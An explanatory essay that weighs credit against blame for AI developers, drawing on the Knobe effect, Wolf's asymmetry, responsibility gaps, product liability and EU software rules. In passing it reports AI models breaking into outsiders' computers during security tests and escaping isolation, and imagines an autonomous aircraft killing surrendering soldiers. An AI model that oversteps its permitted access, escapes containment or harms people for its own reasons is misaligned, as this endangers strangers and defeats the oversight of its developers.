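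Robin received more blame for the harmful post than credit for the useful one in every country, even without AI. If the two scales are comparable, blame was already easier to earn than credit, and chatbots widened the gap mainly by reducing credit. Earp and colleagues caution that the scales may not be comparable, because 60 out of 100 for credit need not mean the same as 60 for blame. Comparisons within each scale are safer evidence.

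### From users to developers

Porsdam Mann and colleagues were concerned mainly with users, and step 3 of their argument does not fit developers. Building a leading model takes years of skilled work and a lot of money. So a developer, unlike someone who types a short request, meets the conditions for credit, at least for the model itself.

Robin is a little closer to a developer when the model is personalised, because Robin's earlier work went into the system that wrote the post. Participants in three countries gave credit for that work. A Singaporean participant explained that the model was based on Robin's own writing and "not statistically derived from the masses". But OpenAI's and Anthropic's models learn from text that many other people wrote, so by that participant's reasoning, some of the credit for what the models produce belongs to those people.

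Developers may also gain some of the credit that users lose. Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame* describes an experiment in which people judged drivers who had consulted an AI navigation assistant. Participants insisted that the assistant was only a tool, yet held it partly responsible for the outcome, more so when the outcome was good than when it was bad. If a developer claims the assistant's share of the credit, the driver gets less credit but still bears most of the blame. But the experiment was about the assistant, and credit for a tool need not pass to the company that made it.

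Step 1, that carelessness is enough for blame, applies to developers as well as users. In an experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants judged a developer about as harshly for running no evaluations of its AI as for ignoring the results for the sake of profit. The comparison is imperfect because the AI also had more freedom to act in one story than in the other.

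*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) describes a psychological model by Bertram Malle and colleagues that links blame for unintended harm to a person's obligation and capacity to prevent it. A developer usually has more capacity to prevent harm than a user, because it can change the training, add safeguards or withhold the AI model. Greater skill can therefore increase a developer's blame for carelessness as well as its credit for success.

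### Proofs from a single prompt

OpenAI's October mathematics release is a hard case because, as Mowshowitz reports, OpenAI prompted its model only once for most of the problems. Porsdam Mann and colleagues would give a member of the public very little credit for a proof obtained by typing one of those prompts, and an OpenAI employee who types the same prompt has shown no more skill.

The effort OpenAI put into the model supports credit for building a system that finds proofs, which is different from credit for any particular proof. If the model had solved a different set of problems, just as many and just as hard, OpenAI's engineers would deserve the same credit, because their work would have been the same. By contrast, a mathematician who spends five years on one conjecture and proves it deserves credit for that proof, and would not have earned it by proving something else.

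Staff can still earn some credit for a particular result, for example by recognising that a neglected problem has become solvable, finding the gap in a first attempt, or tracing the ideas in a proof to the people who had them. Mathematicians value such work, and OpenAI could report who did it and how long it took, much as Porsdam Mann and colleagues want researchers to disclose their prompts. Choosing thousands of problems and running the model on them takes less judgement about each problem.

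Blame for a particular manuscript is easier to earn than credit. If a reasonable check would have caught the sign error in the three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew, and nobody ran one, the company deserves some blame for publishing them, no matter how little effort each took. Whether it was careless depends on what checks it ran and how practical further checks were. But OpenAI can't excuse itself by saying that the model made the mistake, because the company chose to publish the result.

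### Harmful and helpful side effects

People judge side effects in a similarly lopsided way. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, asked 78 people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman. In one story, a vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will raise profits but harm the environment. The chairman says he doesn't care at all about the harm and only wants profit. The programme goes ahead and the environment suffers. In the other story, the programme will help the environment, and the chairman is just as indifferent.

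Of the people who read about the harm, 82 percent said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. Only 23 percent of those who read about the benefit said he had helped it intentionally. The chairman had the same aim, knowledge and control in both stories.

To test whether this was limited to companies and the environment, Knobe gave 42 other people a story about a lieutenant who sends soldiers to take a hill. The order moves them either into the line of fire or out of it, and he doesn't care which. When it put them in danger, 77 percent said he had done so intentionally, and when it took them out of danger, 30 percent did. Across both experiments, people gave an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame and 1.4 for praise.

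Many later experiments have found the same pattern, but researchers disagree about its cause. *The Knobe Effect*, a review of the debate, divides the explanations into those that appeal to people's concept of intentional action and those that do not. Knobe thinks that moral judgements influence how people use the word "intentionally", and suggested that the readiness to blame may explain why they call bad side effects intentional. Frederick Adams and Annie Steadman accept that people talk this way but suspect that they say "intentionally" mainly to express blame, rather than to describe the chairman's state of mind. Edouard Machery proposed in *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action* (2008) that people see the harm as a cost the chairman accepts in exchange for profit, and regard such costs as intentional. A helpful side effect is not a cost, so they judge it differently.

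Machery's explanation fits a developer that keeps a useful training change despite knowing that it increases harmful shortcuts. The developer can truthfully say that the shortcuts were not its goal, but most of Knobe's participants would probably not accept that as an excuse.

Two differences limit the comparison. The chairman knew what would happen, while a developer often knows only that some kind of failure is possible. He also said he did not care, while developers say they care a good deal about both capabilities and safety, so people might blame them less than the chairman for a bad side effect and praise them more for a good one. Knobe also acknowledged that ordinary usage is not a "court of final appeal". His participants could be wrong about what the chairman deserves, just as a developer could be wrong about what it deserves.

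### The freedom to do otherwise

Long before these experiments, the philosopher Susan Wolf argued for unequal standards that make blame harder to earn than praise in one respect. In *Asymmetrical freedom*, Wolf (1980) held that a person can deserve praise for a good action even if they could not have done anything else, but deserves blame for a bad action only if they could have.

In one of Wolf's examples, a woman sees a boy drowning and immediately jumps in to save him. She understands the situation so well, and her moral commitment is so strong, that she could not have stood by. It would be strange to praise her less for that. Someone who steals because of kleptomania also could not have done otherwise, but in that case the inability seems to be an excuse. For Wolf, the freedom that matters is the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons, which the rescuer is using and the kleptomaniac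 lacks.

In *Responsibility, Freedom, and Reason*, Fischer and Ravizza (1992) try to show that the two standards are the same. They imagine Joe, who decides to push a child off a pier into violent surf. Max has secretly put a device in Joe's brain that would force him to do it if he hesitated. Joe never hesitates, so the device does nothing. He could not have done otherwise, yet he is clearly to blame. In a matching case, Martha rescues a child, and guilt would have compelled her to do so if she had considered walking away. She deserves praise even though she had no alternative. Fischer and Ravizza conclude that neither praise nor blame requires the ability to do otherwise.

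They concede that a much weaker version of Wolf's claim might hold if it covered only people whose actions result from whatever makes those actions unavoidable. Joe's case would not count against that version, because Max's device never affects what Joe does. Mayr (2019), in *Alternative possibilities and asymmetry*, defends another restricted version. He argues that moral norms sometimes forbid a person even to treat an action as an option, so a good person's inability to do it can reflect those norms.

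Dana Nelkin developed Wolf's view in the 2011 book *Making Sense of Freedom and Responsibility*. According to Rosell's (2014) review, one of Nelkin's arguments starts from the principle that a person ought to do something only if they can do it. If someone deserves blame for an action, they ought not to have done it, so they must have been able to refrain. The argument has no counterpart for praise, because praising an action does not imply that the person ought to have done something else.

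Nelkin also considers an argument from fairness. It seems unfair to expose people to sanctions they had no chance to avoid, but nobody complains of having had no chance to avoid doing good. Nelkin doubts this argument too, because whether someone deserves blame is a separate question from whether anyone should punish them. Rosell objects that undeserved praise is also unfair. He argues that giving a student an undeserved A is as serious a mistake as giving an undeserved F. His point is especially strong in mathematics, where researchers compete for priority and a company that takes too much credit for a proof may leave too little for the people whose ideas it used.

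Wolf and Nelkin offer developers a possible excuse. A developer might argue that nobody knows how to prevent a certain failure, and that it cannot deserve blame for failing to do the impossible. That would be a good answer to anyone who blamed it for not making a perfectly safe model. But the developer could still have chosen not to run the test or release the model, even if that meant falling behind a competitor.

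The argument about praise helps developers even less. Wolf's rescuer deserves moral praise because she does the right thing for the right reasons. A company that claims credit for a proof is asking people to recognise its skill, and nothing in Wolf's argument lowers the level of skill the company must show.

### Which unequal standards would excuse developers

Under the parity principle, the minimum control a developer needs over an outcome is the same for deserving credit as for deserving blame. A developer can keep the credit while using weak control as an excuse only if blame requires more control than credit and its own control falls between the two minimums. Porsdam Mann and colleagues write about effort and carelessness rather than amounts of control, but the natural way to extend their thesis is to say that blame requires less control than credit.

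If the control needed for blame (*b*) is lower than the control needed for credit (*c*), both halves of the dilemma still hold. A developer with enough control to deserve credit has more than enough to deserve blame, and one with too little for blame also has too little for credit. A developer whose control falls between *b* and *c* can deserve blame but not credit, whereas the asymmetry requires credit without blame.

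Wolf and Nelkin add a condition for blame, but it excuses only a developer that had no alternative. Under the credit–blame asymmetry thesis, a developer that argues it had little control over its model undermines its claim to credit before it escapes any blame.

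## The case that AI leaves no one to credit or blame

Some philosophers think nobody controls a learning machine enough to deserve blame for its failures. If they are right, developers may not deserve credit for its successes either.

### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) begins with machines that do not learn. The operator can find out from a manual what such a machine will do, and so can control it. Someone who burns down their house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Occasionally nobody is responsible, and society accepts the loss. His example is a vehicle on Mars that falls into a hole while a NASA technician is steering it through a sandstorm, with signals that take 20 minutes to arrive.

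Matthias argued that learning machines would produce more and more harms for which nobody is responsible. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person deserves blame for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it and could have predicted what it would do.
2. A learning machine acts on rules it has picked up from experience, which its makers did not write and cannot inspect.
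3. So its makers can neither predict nor control its particular actions.
4. Its operators can't do so either, because no manual can list everything it will do, and it often works too fast or too far away for anyone to supervise.
5. So some of the harm it does is nobody's fault.

In one of his examples, a lift that learns an office tower's traffic patterns leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses a meeting, which costs a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lift will eventually reach the shortest average waiting time, but it could not have predicted this wait. The lift also has to make mistakes, because it learns by trial and error. In another example, a robot dog discovers that galloping saves its battery and runs into a small child.

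Matthias knew that manufacturers could predict errors statistically, for instance that 97 percent of lifts might perform within 1 percent of their best. He dismissed such figures because they do not guarantee that a machine will make no errors. But people rarely demand a guarantee before they blame someone. A haulage company that knows its worn tyres will cause about three crashes a year can't excuse itself by saying that it did not know where they would happen. Step 1 is plausible if a person only has to foresee the kind of harm, but the conclusion follows only if they have to foresee the particular instance.

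His best examples also keep learning while people use them, but a language model's internal numbers usually stay fixed after release. The developer can therefore test the same model the public will get. Nobody wrote that model's rules, so step 2 still largely applies, but step 3 is weaker than it was for the lift.

### Killer robots

Matthias thought society had to either give up learning machines or live with the gap, and that giving them up was unrealistic. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that armies should give them up. He imagined an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It knows they are surrendering but kills them for a reason of its own, perhaps to avoid having to guard prisoners. Sparrow asked who should stand trial for the war crime.

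The programmers deserve blame if they were careless. But they may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong people, and a system that learns can make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compared blaming the programmers for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving their care.

The commanding officer accepted a risk by sending the aircraft out, much as an officer who fires artillery accepts that some shells will miss. Sparrow thought this comparison worked for existing weapons. But a shell does not choose its target, and if a weapon really chooses its own, the officer's orders influence its actions without determining them.

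The only remaining candidate for blame is the aircraft itself. Sparrow argued that it makes sense to blame something only if people could punish it, and that punishment has to make its target suffer. He thought the suffering must be real enough that people who punished the wrong machine would feel they owed it compensation. He did not expect any weapon to meet this condition in the foreseeable future.

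Sparrow compared such weapons to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but do not understand them well enough to deserve full blame. Since he held that a war can be just only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it, he concluded that using these weapons would be unethical. A developer that uses his argument to escape blame therefore also gives a reason not to deploy its model, although that reason is weaker outside war.

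The argument depends on Sparrow's claim that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. That claim is doubtful even for people. In 2024, juries in Michigan convicted both parents of a school shooter of involuntary manslaughter, although a judge had already sentenced their son to life in prison. The son was 15 at the time and still in his parents' care, so Sparrow's comparison with grown-up children does not apply to him. The comparison does not apply to OpenAI's July tests either, because the company was running the models itself.

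Other critics think Sparrow looked too narrowly for someone to hold responsible, or misdescribed the machine. Marcus Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command already distributes responsibility among many people, and can do so for robots too. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* objects that a weapon cannot coherently be described as making genuine decisions without being responsible for them. Sparrow's example of child soldiers is a fair answer, since they make genuine decisions but are not responsible for them.

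### The achievement gap

John Danaher and Sven Nyholm (2020) described the same problem for good results in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*. They judge an achievement by how valuable the result is, whether the person contributed to it by more than luck, how much effort or time they put in, and whether they acted voluntarily. Winning the lottery is not an achievement, for example, because the winner contributed nothing beyond buying a ticket. No single criterion settles the matter, since someone who runs a marathon at gunpoint has still achieved something.

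Danaher and Nyholm worry mainly about workers. A warehouse worker who follows a route chosen by an algorithm may run as far as before but no longer plans anything. They also apply this reasoning to people who build AI. In their view, AlphaGo's programmers were not "in any meaningful sense, responsible for its specific successful moves", because the program had worked out its own strategies. That conflicts with the common view that DeepMind deserves credit for move 37, unless the credit is for building a program that could find such moves.

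Steps 2 and 3 of Matthias's argument are about how a machine works, so they apply equally to its good and bad results. If credit requires control and prediction, as blame does in step 1, nobody deserves credit for the machine's successes. A developer that uses the argument to avoid blame for a break-in by its AI will find it hard to explain why it deserves credit for a proof the AI produced.

The developer could reply that it deserves credit for building a model able to find such proofs, whatever it knew about this one. But that is credit for earlier decisions rather than for the proof, and critics can likewise blame the developer for the decisions it made before a break-in.

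Some philosophers doubt that the achievement gap is as serious as it sounds. Daniel Tigard, in *Workplace automation without achievement gaps*, accepts that automation threatens meaningful work but thinks talk of gaps rests on conceptual ambiguities. Lucas Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, separates a weak version of the thesis, that such gaps may appear, from a stronger one. Danaher and Nyholm themselves suggest emphasizing team achievements more. DeepMind's team might then share credit that no member deserves alone, but a team can share blame in the same way.

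### Tracing blame to an earlier decision

A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but could have chosen not to drink before driving. The most common answer to the responsibility gap is what philosophers call tracing, which bases responsibility on an earlier decision like this one. Nobody at a company controls what its model does in a given minute, but people there decided to build, test and release it.

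Matthias partly conceded this in a footnote. He wrote that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings, but called this "a different point" and added that there might have been no safer system to sell. For AI developers it is hardly a separate point, because most of their critics complain about decisions like these, about what to sell and what warnings to give.

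The lack of a safer alternative is a better excuse in some cases than in others. Matthias also discussed a program that looks for lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. If that was the best anyone could do, a healthy patient who receives a false diagnosis may have nobody to blame. A developer that tests a model's hacking skills with its monitoring software off has a weaker excuse, because it could have left the software on.

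Tracing blame back to earlier decisions leaves nobody to blame if all those decisions were reasonable. It also tends to make people blameworthy for a decision rather than for everything that followed. The International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga in 2012 of enlisting children and using them in combat. The conviction did not cover what those children went on to do. Similarly, a developer might deserve blame for running a reckless test, but not for the model's choice of victim. Andrew Khoury thinks people are blameworthy only for their acts of will, so on his view there would be no blame beyond that for running the test.

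The same limits apply when people trace credit for a proof back to whoever trained the model and chose the problem.

### Doubts about the gap

Cindy Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, sorts philosophers into those who doubt that responsibility gaps exist, those who accept them without much concern, and those who worry about them. The doubters include Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer, who argue that everyday ideas about responsibility can cope with new technology. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, rejects both the pessimists who want a moratorium on AI and the optimists who want to bridge the gap, because he thinks there is no gap. He thinks the practice of holding people responsible is flexible enough to take in new kinds of machine.

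Johannes Himmelreich disputes the premise about control. He argues that a commander who can choose whether to send out an autonomous weapon has some control over whether it does harm, even without choosing its target. If sending it out raises the chance of a massacre from zero to 2 percent, for example, the commander has that much control over whether a massacre happens.

The doubters are right that many apparent responsibility gaps are really carelessness or bad luck. Nobody speaks of a responsibility gap when lightning kills a walker, and nobody would in the case of Matthias's technician. AI is different because people chose to build it and often profit from it, and because its actions can look like wrongdoing. Victims therefore have a reason to demand an answer, but these differences do not prove that anyone deserves blame.

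Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci think the debate treats several problems as one, and they distinguish four gaps. The examples in this table are illustrations.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | A carefully tested model escapes through a flaw that nobody had reason to suspect. |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain the action to the people affected | Engineers cannot tell a victim why the model chose its server. |
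| Public accountability | An institution that can account for its decisions to citizens | An office refuses a benefit on a model's advice and cannot give its reasons. |
| Active responsibility | People who see it as their job to prevent harm | Each team assumes that another has checked the isolation. |

Matthias's argument concerns the first of these gaps. Even if the argument succeeds, a developer may still owe people an explanation, and the developer can close the last gap by giving someone the job of checking.

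*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems need not create a responsibility gap, and that a gap need not be a problem. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher goes further and argues that people should sometimes welcome one. Some decisions are tragic because every option wrongs somebody, as when two patients need the last bed in intensive care. Leaving such a decision to a machine could spare a doctor a heavy burden. This argument is of little use to a developer whose model breaks into a stranger's computers, because nobody had a tragic choice to hand over to the model.

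### Taking responsibility without fault

Maximilian Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that people can be responsible without being at fault. On his account, a person is answerable for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind, even if they did everything the duty required. His example is a careful lorry driver who runs over a child who could not have been seen in time, a case Bernard Williams invented to discuss the special regret the driver would feel. In Kiener's view, the child's parents may ask the driver what happened, and the driver owes them a reply, though it may be as short as "I did my best, but I failed".

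Kiener argues that a driver who shrugged off the death as bad luck would wrong the parents again, and that a duty to answer best explains why. He admits that this argument is not conclusive. David Shoemaker, for example, thinks that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, so the driver would not be answerable for the death. One could also hold that the driver owes the parents kindness without being responsible for anything.

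If the lorry drives itself, many people meet Kiener's two conditions, including the software engineers, the testers, the designers of the warning display and perhaps the user. He concludes that AI creates an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. But being answerable is much weaker than being to blame. Anyone who shows that they took proper care can still escape blame, so a developer could accept Kiener's view without admitting fault.

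Trystan Goetze similarly argues that computing professionals have a duty to take responsibility for the autonomous systems they design. Parents do something like this when they apologise for their child breaking a neighbour's window, even if they could not have prevented it. Anthropic came close to this in how it approached its repairs after the test incidents.

A company can take pride in its model's proof the way parents take pride in what their children do. If its tie to the model is close enough to justify that pride, it should also apologize when the model fails. But this kind of pride is weaker than credit for skill, just as a chess champion's parents may be delighted but don't get the trophy.

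### Many hands

The abundance of responsibility that Kiener describes raises the problem of many hands again, and the problem has grown worse as companies assemble AI agents from parts made by others. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an agent as a coordinating program that sends requests to a language model and to outside tools, such as a search engine. Different people may have made these parts for different purposes. If a tool returns false results, the coordinating program is supposed to reject them, so the program's maker may share the blame for the tool's error.

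An AI's instructions also come from several sources. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) lists the deployer's standing instructions, the user's request, the model's own text, other agents and data from the environment, and argues that nobody involved has complete control. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), discussing people who turn to chatbots for advice, warns of "mutual deflection", in which everyone plays down their own part by pointing to complexity and emergent behaviour.

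None of this shows that each person deserves less blame. Someone with incomplete control still has some control. If any one of five managers could have stopped a reckless release and none did, each may be fully to blame for it.

Sometimes, though, a group's decision is hard to attribute to its members. Suppose a company's rule is to release a model if a majority of three managers finds the testing adequate and a majority finds the monitoring adequate.

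| | Is the testing adequate? | Is the monitoring adequate? | So should the company release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manager B | Yes | No | No |
| Manager C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Because the managers vote on the two questions separately, the company releases a model that two of the three thought it should hold back. This is called a discursive dilemma. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) reports a result by Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees that, for decisions of this kind, only a dictatorship, in which one person determines the outcome, can avoid both gaps in responsibility and its fragmentation among different people. A company that requires one named executive to approve every release comes close to this. The company gains someone who can clearly answer for the decision, but loses a group that can overrule a bad one.

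### The moral crumple zone

When many people contribute to a harm, the blame may fall on the person closest to it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone" because they take the blame and so protect the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software had not correctly identified her, and Uber kept the manufacturer's automatic emergency braking off whenever the computer was driving. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

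The person nearest the harm can be at fault. Federal investigators found that the Uber safety driver had been looking at a phone, and named this as the probable cause of the crash. They also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about their tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. A crumple zone is unfair when a person gets more blame than their control justified. It is reasonable to worry that this happened at xAI, which blamed a single employee for Grok's censored sources, although the company's review process should have caught the change.

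Chatbot users can end up in the same position. A notice telling them to check the answers shifts some responsibility to them, which is fair if checking is easy but less fair if they asked because they could not judge the answer themselves.

### Whether an AI could deserve credit or blame

If people are too far from a model's actions to deserve credit or blame for them, perhaps the model itself does. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes two camps. One holds that a sufficiently complex AI could be a moral agent if it reasons, interacts with others and makes judgements about right and wrong. The other says current systems lack something essential, such as consciousness, moral understanding or the ability to act for reasons.

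Some model behaviour supports the first camp. During Anthropic's security tests, an unreleased model stopped its attack once it concluded that the target was real. The model seems to have recognised a reason to stop and acted on it, which is roughly the first element of guidance control. It is much less clear that the model meets the second element, which is seeing itself as responsible for its behaviour.

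*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) argues that responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to something and be the author of its actions. On this view, language models can do neither, because they generate text by calculating probabilities for the next token. A critic could reply that describing how brain cells pass signals would not show that people never choose. The point about commitment is harder to dismiss, because a model that makes a promise in one conversation may have no record of it in the next unless somebody has given it a memory.

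Blaming a model would also have little of its usual effect. A developer can retrain or withdraw the model, but on Sparrow's view this is punishment only if the model suffers. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* challenges that conclusion and looks for reasons to punish robots. But even if punishment improved a robot's behaviour, that would show only that punishing it was useful, not that the robot deserved it.

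A legal person, such as a company, can own property, sign contracts and be sued for harm without being a moral agent. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) therefore treats personhood as a practical tool, and considers the case of an AI with no identifiable owner. For example, people might rely on an AI to settle disputes and keep using it after its owner has gone. If it then did harm, giving it legal standing could at least let the victims sue it.

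Pope Leo XIV argued against legal personhood for AI on October 30, 2026, when he spoke to AI scientists at the Vatican. The Pontifical Academy for Life and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, organised the meeting. According to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*, he said that machines are "tools, not persons", and that granting them this status "risks obscuring human responsibility" and leaving victims to face "a faceless entity". AFPBB News (2026), AFP's Japanese news service, reported that he wanted responsibility to rest clearly with the humans who develop these systems. He also said that AI feels neither joy nor pain, which by Sparrow's standard would rule out punishing it.

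Legal personhood for an AI would not have to excuse anyone. The law can hold one party responsible without releasing another, as it did in the case of the Michigan parents, and it could do the same for an AI and its developer. But the Pope worries about how people would use the new status, and limited liability offers a precedent for that worry. Shareholders usually lose no more than they invested when their company does harm, and a developer could seek similar protection by making its AI the party to sue. Victims would then depend on whatever money the AI had. If the law made developers supply that money, suing them directly would be simpler, unless the developer no longer exists or can't be found.

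In January 2023, the journal *Nature* ruled that a language model could not be an author, because authors are accountable for their work and a model cannot be. Under that rule, only someone who can be blamed for a paper's errors can be credited as its author. People who publish a model's proof under their own names take responsibility for its errors, even those the model alone made.

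## The case for making developers pay without proving blame

Even if nobody deserves blame for a harm, the victim bears its cost unless a court makes someone else pay or an insurer covers it. Supporters of strict liability, the duty to pay for harm without proof of fault, think whoever profits from a risky activity should bear its losses. Under such a rule, a developer could keep the credit for its model's proofs and deny all blame for a break-in, but it would still have to pay for the damage.

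### Benefits and burdens

The idea that burdens should follow benefits is very old. English lawyers expressed it in the Latin maxim *qui sentit commodum sentire debet et onus*, which means that whoever enjoys the benefit ought also to bear the burden. In Justinian's *Digest*, a sixth-century collection of Roman legal writing, the jurist Paul stated the converse, that the benefits of a thing should naturally go to the person who will bear its disadvantages.

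Employers are already subject to a similar rule. In *Cabral*, Ralphs was liable for its truck driver's carelessness whether or not the company itself had been careless. One common justification is that the driver was working for the company's profit, so the company should also bear the losses from the driving.

On this view, it is unfair for a company to keep the gains from a risk while strangers bear the losses. Helen Nissenbaum made a similar complaint about software companies. But profit alone is too broad a test, because many people profit from AI. A law firm may earn more by using a model than the developer earns by selling access to it. Supporters of the principle therefore usually want to hold liable whoever both runs the activity and profits from it.

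### An exploding bottle

Modern product liability owes a good deal to *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.* (1944). Gladys Escola, a waitress in California, was putting bottles of Coca-Cola into a restaurant refrigerator when one exploded and badly cut her hand. The state's Supreme Court upheld her award because a jury could infer from the explosion itself that the bottler had been negligent.

Justice Roger Traynor agreed that she should win, but he wrote that a manufacturer should pay whenever a defect in its product injures someone, even if the manufacturer was not negligent. He argued that manufacturers, unlike the public, can anticipate some dangers and stop others from recurring. An injury can also ruin one person, but a manufacturer can insure against it, so that the loss is "distributed among the public as a cost of doing business". He added that a victim can rarely find out what went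 wrong inside a factory.

Unlike the old maxim, these reasons apply equally to a manufacturer that is losing money. They also fit AI developers rather well, because a developer can retrain or withdraw its model, spread the cost of an accident over millions of users, and read records of the model's behaviour that a victim has never seen.

Traynor's view became law in California in 1963, when he wrote for a unanimous court in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products*. A piece of wood had flown out of a home power tool and struck the man using it. Most other American states soon adopted similar rules. The European Union (EU) has had its own since 1985, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*.

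### Three kinds of defect

In a product liability claim, the victim has to show that the product had a defect. An injury alone is not enough, because a good kitchen knife is sharp and can cut a finger. American lawyers recognise three kinds of defect.

| Defect | When a product has one | Does the manufacturer's care matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | It departs from its intended design, as a cracked bottle does. | No |
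| Design | A reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. | To a large extent |
| Warning | Reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk. | To a large extent |

Only the rule for manufacturing defects is fully strict. For design defects and inadequate warnings, a court has to decide what was reasonable and foreseeable, as it does in a negligence case.

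Some courts rely less on fault. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the Supreme Court of California let a victim prove a design defect by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Alternatively, the victim could show that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer then had to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. This second test still weighs benefits against risks, as negligence law does, but the jury judges the product rather than the manufacturer's conduct.

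The consumer test suits simple failures better than complicated ones. Most people would expect a chatbot not to tell a child to drink bleach, but few know how securely a developer can isolate a model that is good at hacking.

Every copy of a model is normally the same, so a failure looks like a design defect. The victim then has to discuss alternative designs, which involves much of the same argument as proving fault. But a victim might instead say that the model departed from its intended design, especially if the developer had published a description of how it should behave. The failure would then be a manufacturing defect, and the developer would be liable even if it had been careful. The developer's statement that the behaviour was "unintended" would then help the victim. A court could reply that the design is the trained model itself, which the developer copied perfectly.

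Product liability also fits poorly when a developer hasn't put anything on sale, as in an internal test, but a different kind of strict liability might apply. Since *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which water from a new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine, common-law courts have made people pay for harm caused by certain unusually dangerous activities even if they took care. Blasting with dynamite is the standard American example. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, argued in 2024 that courts should treat the development of the most advanced AI the same way. To agree, a court would probably have to find that the activity remains highly dangerous even when everyone is careful.

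### A precaution worth $3 million

Suppose a developer's AI agents have a 2 percent chance each year of doing $300 million of harm to strangers. A precaution that costs $2 million a year would halve that chance. The expected loss, which is the probability of the harm multiplied by its size, would fall from $6 million a year to $3 million.

The precaution therefore saves $3 million for $2 million, and a developer that omits it is negligent. Judge Learned Hand put this reasoning into a formula in 1947. In its modern form, a person must take a precaution if

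B < (P₀ − P₁) × L

where B is its cost, P₀ and P₁ are the probabilities of harm without it and with it, and L is the size of the harm. Here $2 million is less than 1 percent of $300 million.

The developer will choose whichever course costs it less, so the result depends on what it would have to pay for.

| | Developer's expected yearly cost without the precaution | Developer's expected yearly cost with the precaution | Victims' expected yearly loss after the developer chooses |
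|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | $2 million | $6 million |
| Negligence | $6 million | $2 million | $3 million |
| Strict liability | $6 million | $5 million | $0 |

The developer takes the precaution under either liability rule, but the remaining $3 million a year in expected harm falls on the victims under negligence and on the developer under strict liability. In most years nobody is harmed, but in about one year in a hundred victims suffer $300 million of harm, and under negligence they get no compensation because the developer was careful.

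The example assumes that the court knows these numbers. If the victim's lawyers never find out that the precaution existed, they will struggle to prove negligence. A developer that must pay for harm whether or not it was at fault has a reason to look for precautions that no court has heard of. It also risks less by keeping a record of the precautions it considered and rejected.

### Care and the level of activity

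In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), the economist Steven Shavell pointed out that negligence law gives people a reason to be careful in what they do but, unlike strict liability, little reason to do less of it.

Suppose the agents in the example earn the developer $4 million a year before it pays for the precaution, and benefit nobody else. The precaution and the remaining harm together cost $5 million a year, so the world would be better off without the agents. Under negligence, the developer pays only for the precaution, so it makes $2 million a year and keeps running the agents. Under strict liability, it would lose $1 million a year, so it would shut them down.

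A court could in theory decide that running the agents at all was negligent, but it would have to estimate what they were worth to the developer, which is difficult. For similar reasons, courts consider how fast a motorist was driving but not whether the trip was necessary.

Security tests show how this might matter for AI. In a July search, Anthropic found about one harmful run in every 23,500. At that rate, a company that doubles the number of runs can expect twice as many harmful ones, however carefully its staff set up each test. A judge in a negligence case would look at the set-up, so a company would have little reason to consider how many runs it needed unless it expected to pay for every harmful one.

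Shavell's argument is strongest when the victims are strangers to the seller. Customers who understand a risk will pay less for a risky product, so the seller already has a reason to reduce the risk. Hugging Face had no such bargain with OpenAI. The argument is weaker when victims could also avoid accidents by cutting back on their own activity. Shavell showed that no ordinary liability rule then leads both sides to choose the right level of activity.

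### Europe's new rules for software

The EU is about to make software developers pay for defects without proof of fault. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers products placed on the market or put into service from December 9, 2026. The original text would have started a day later, but the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed the date.

Lawyers had long disagreed about whether the 1985 rules covered software. The new definition of "product" explicitly includes software, and the preamble gives AI systems as an example. A product is defective if it is less safe than people have a right to expect or than the law requires. A victim has to prove a defect but doesn't have to prove that anybody was careless.

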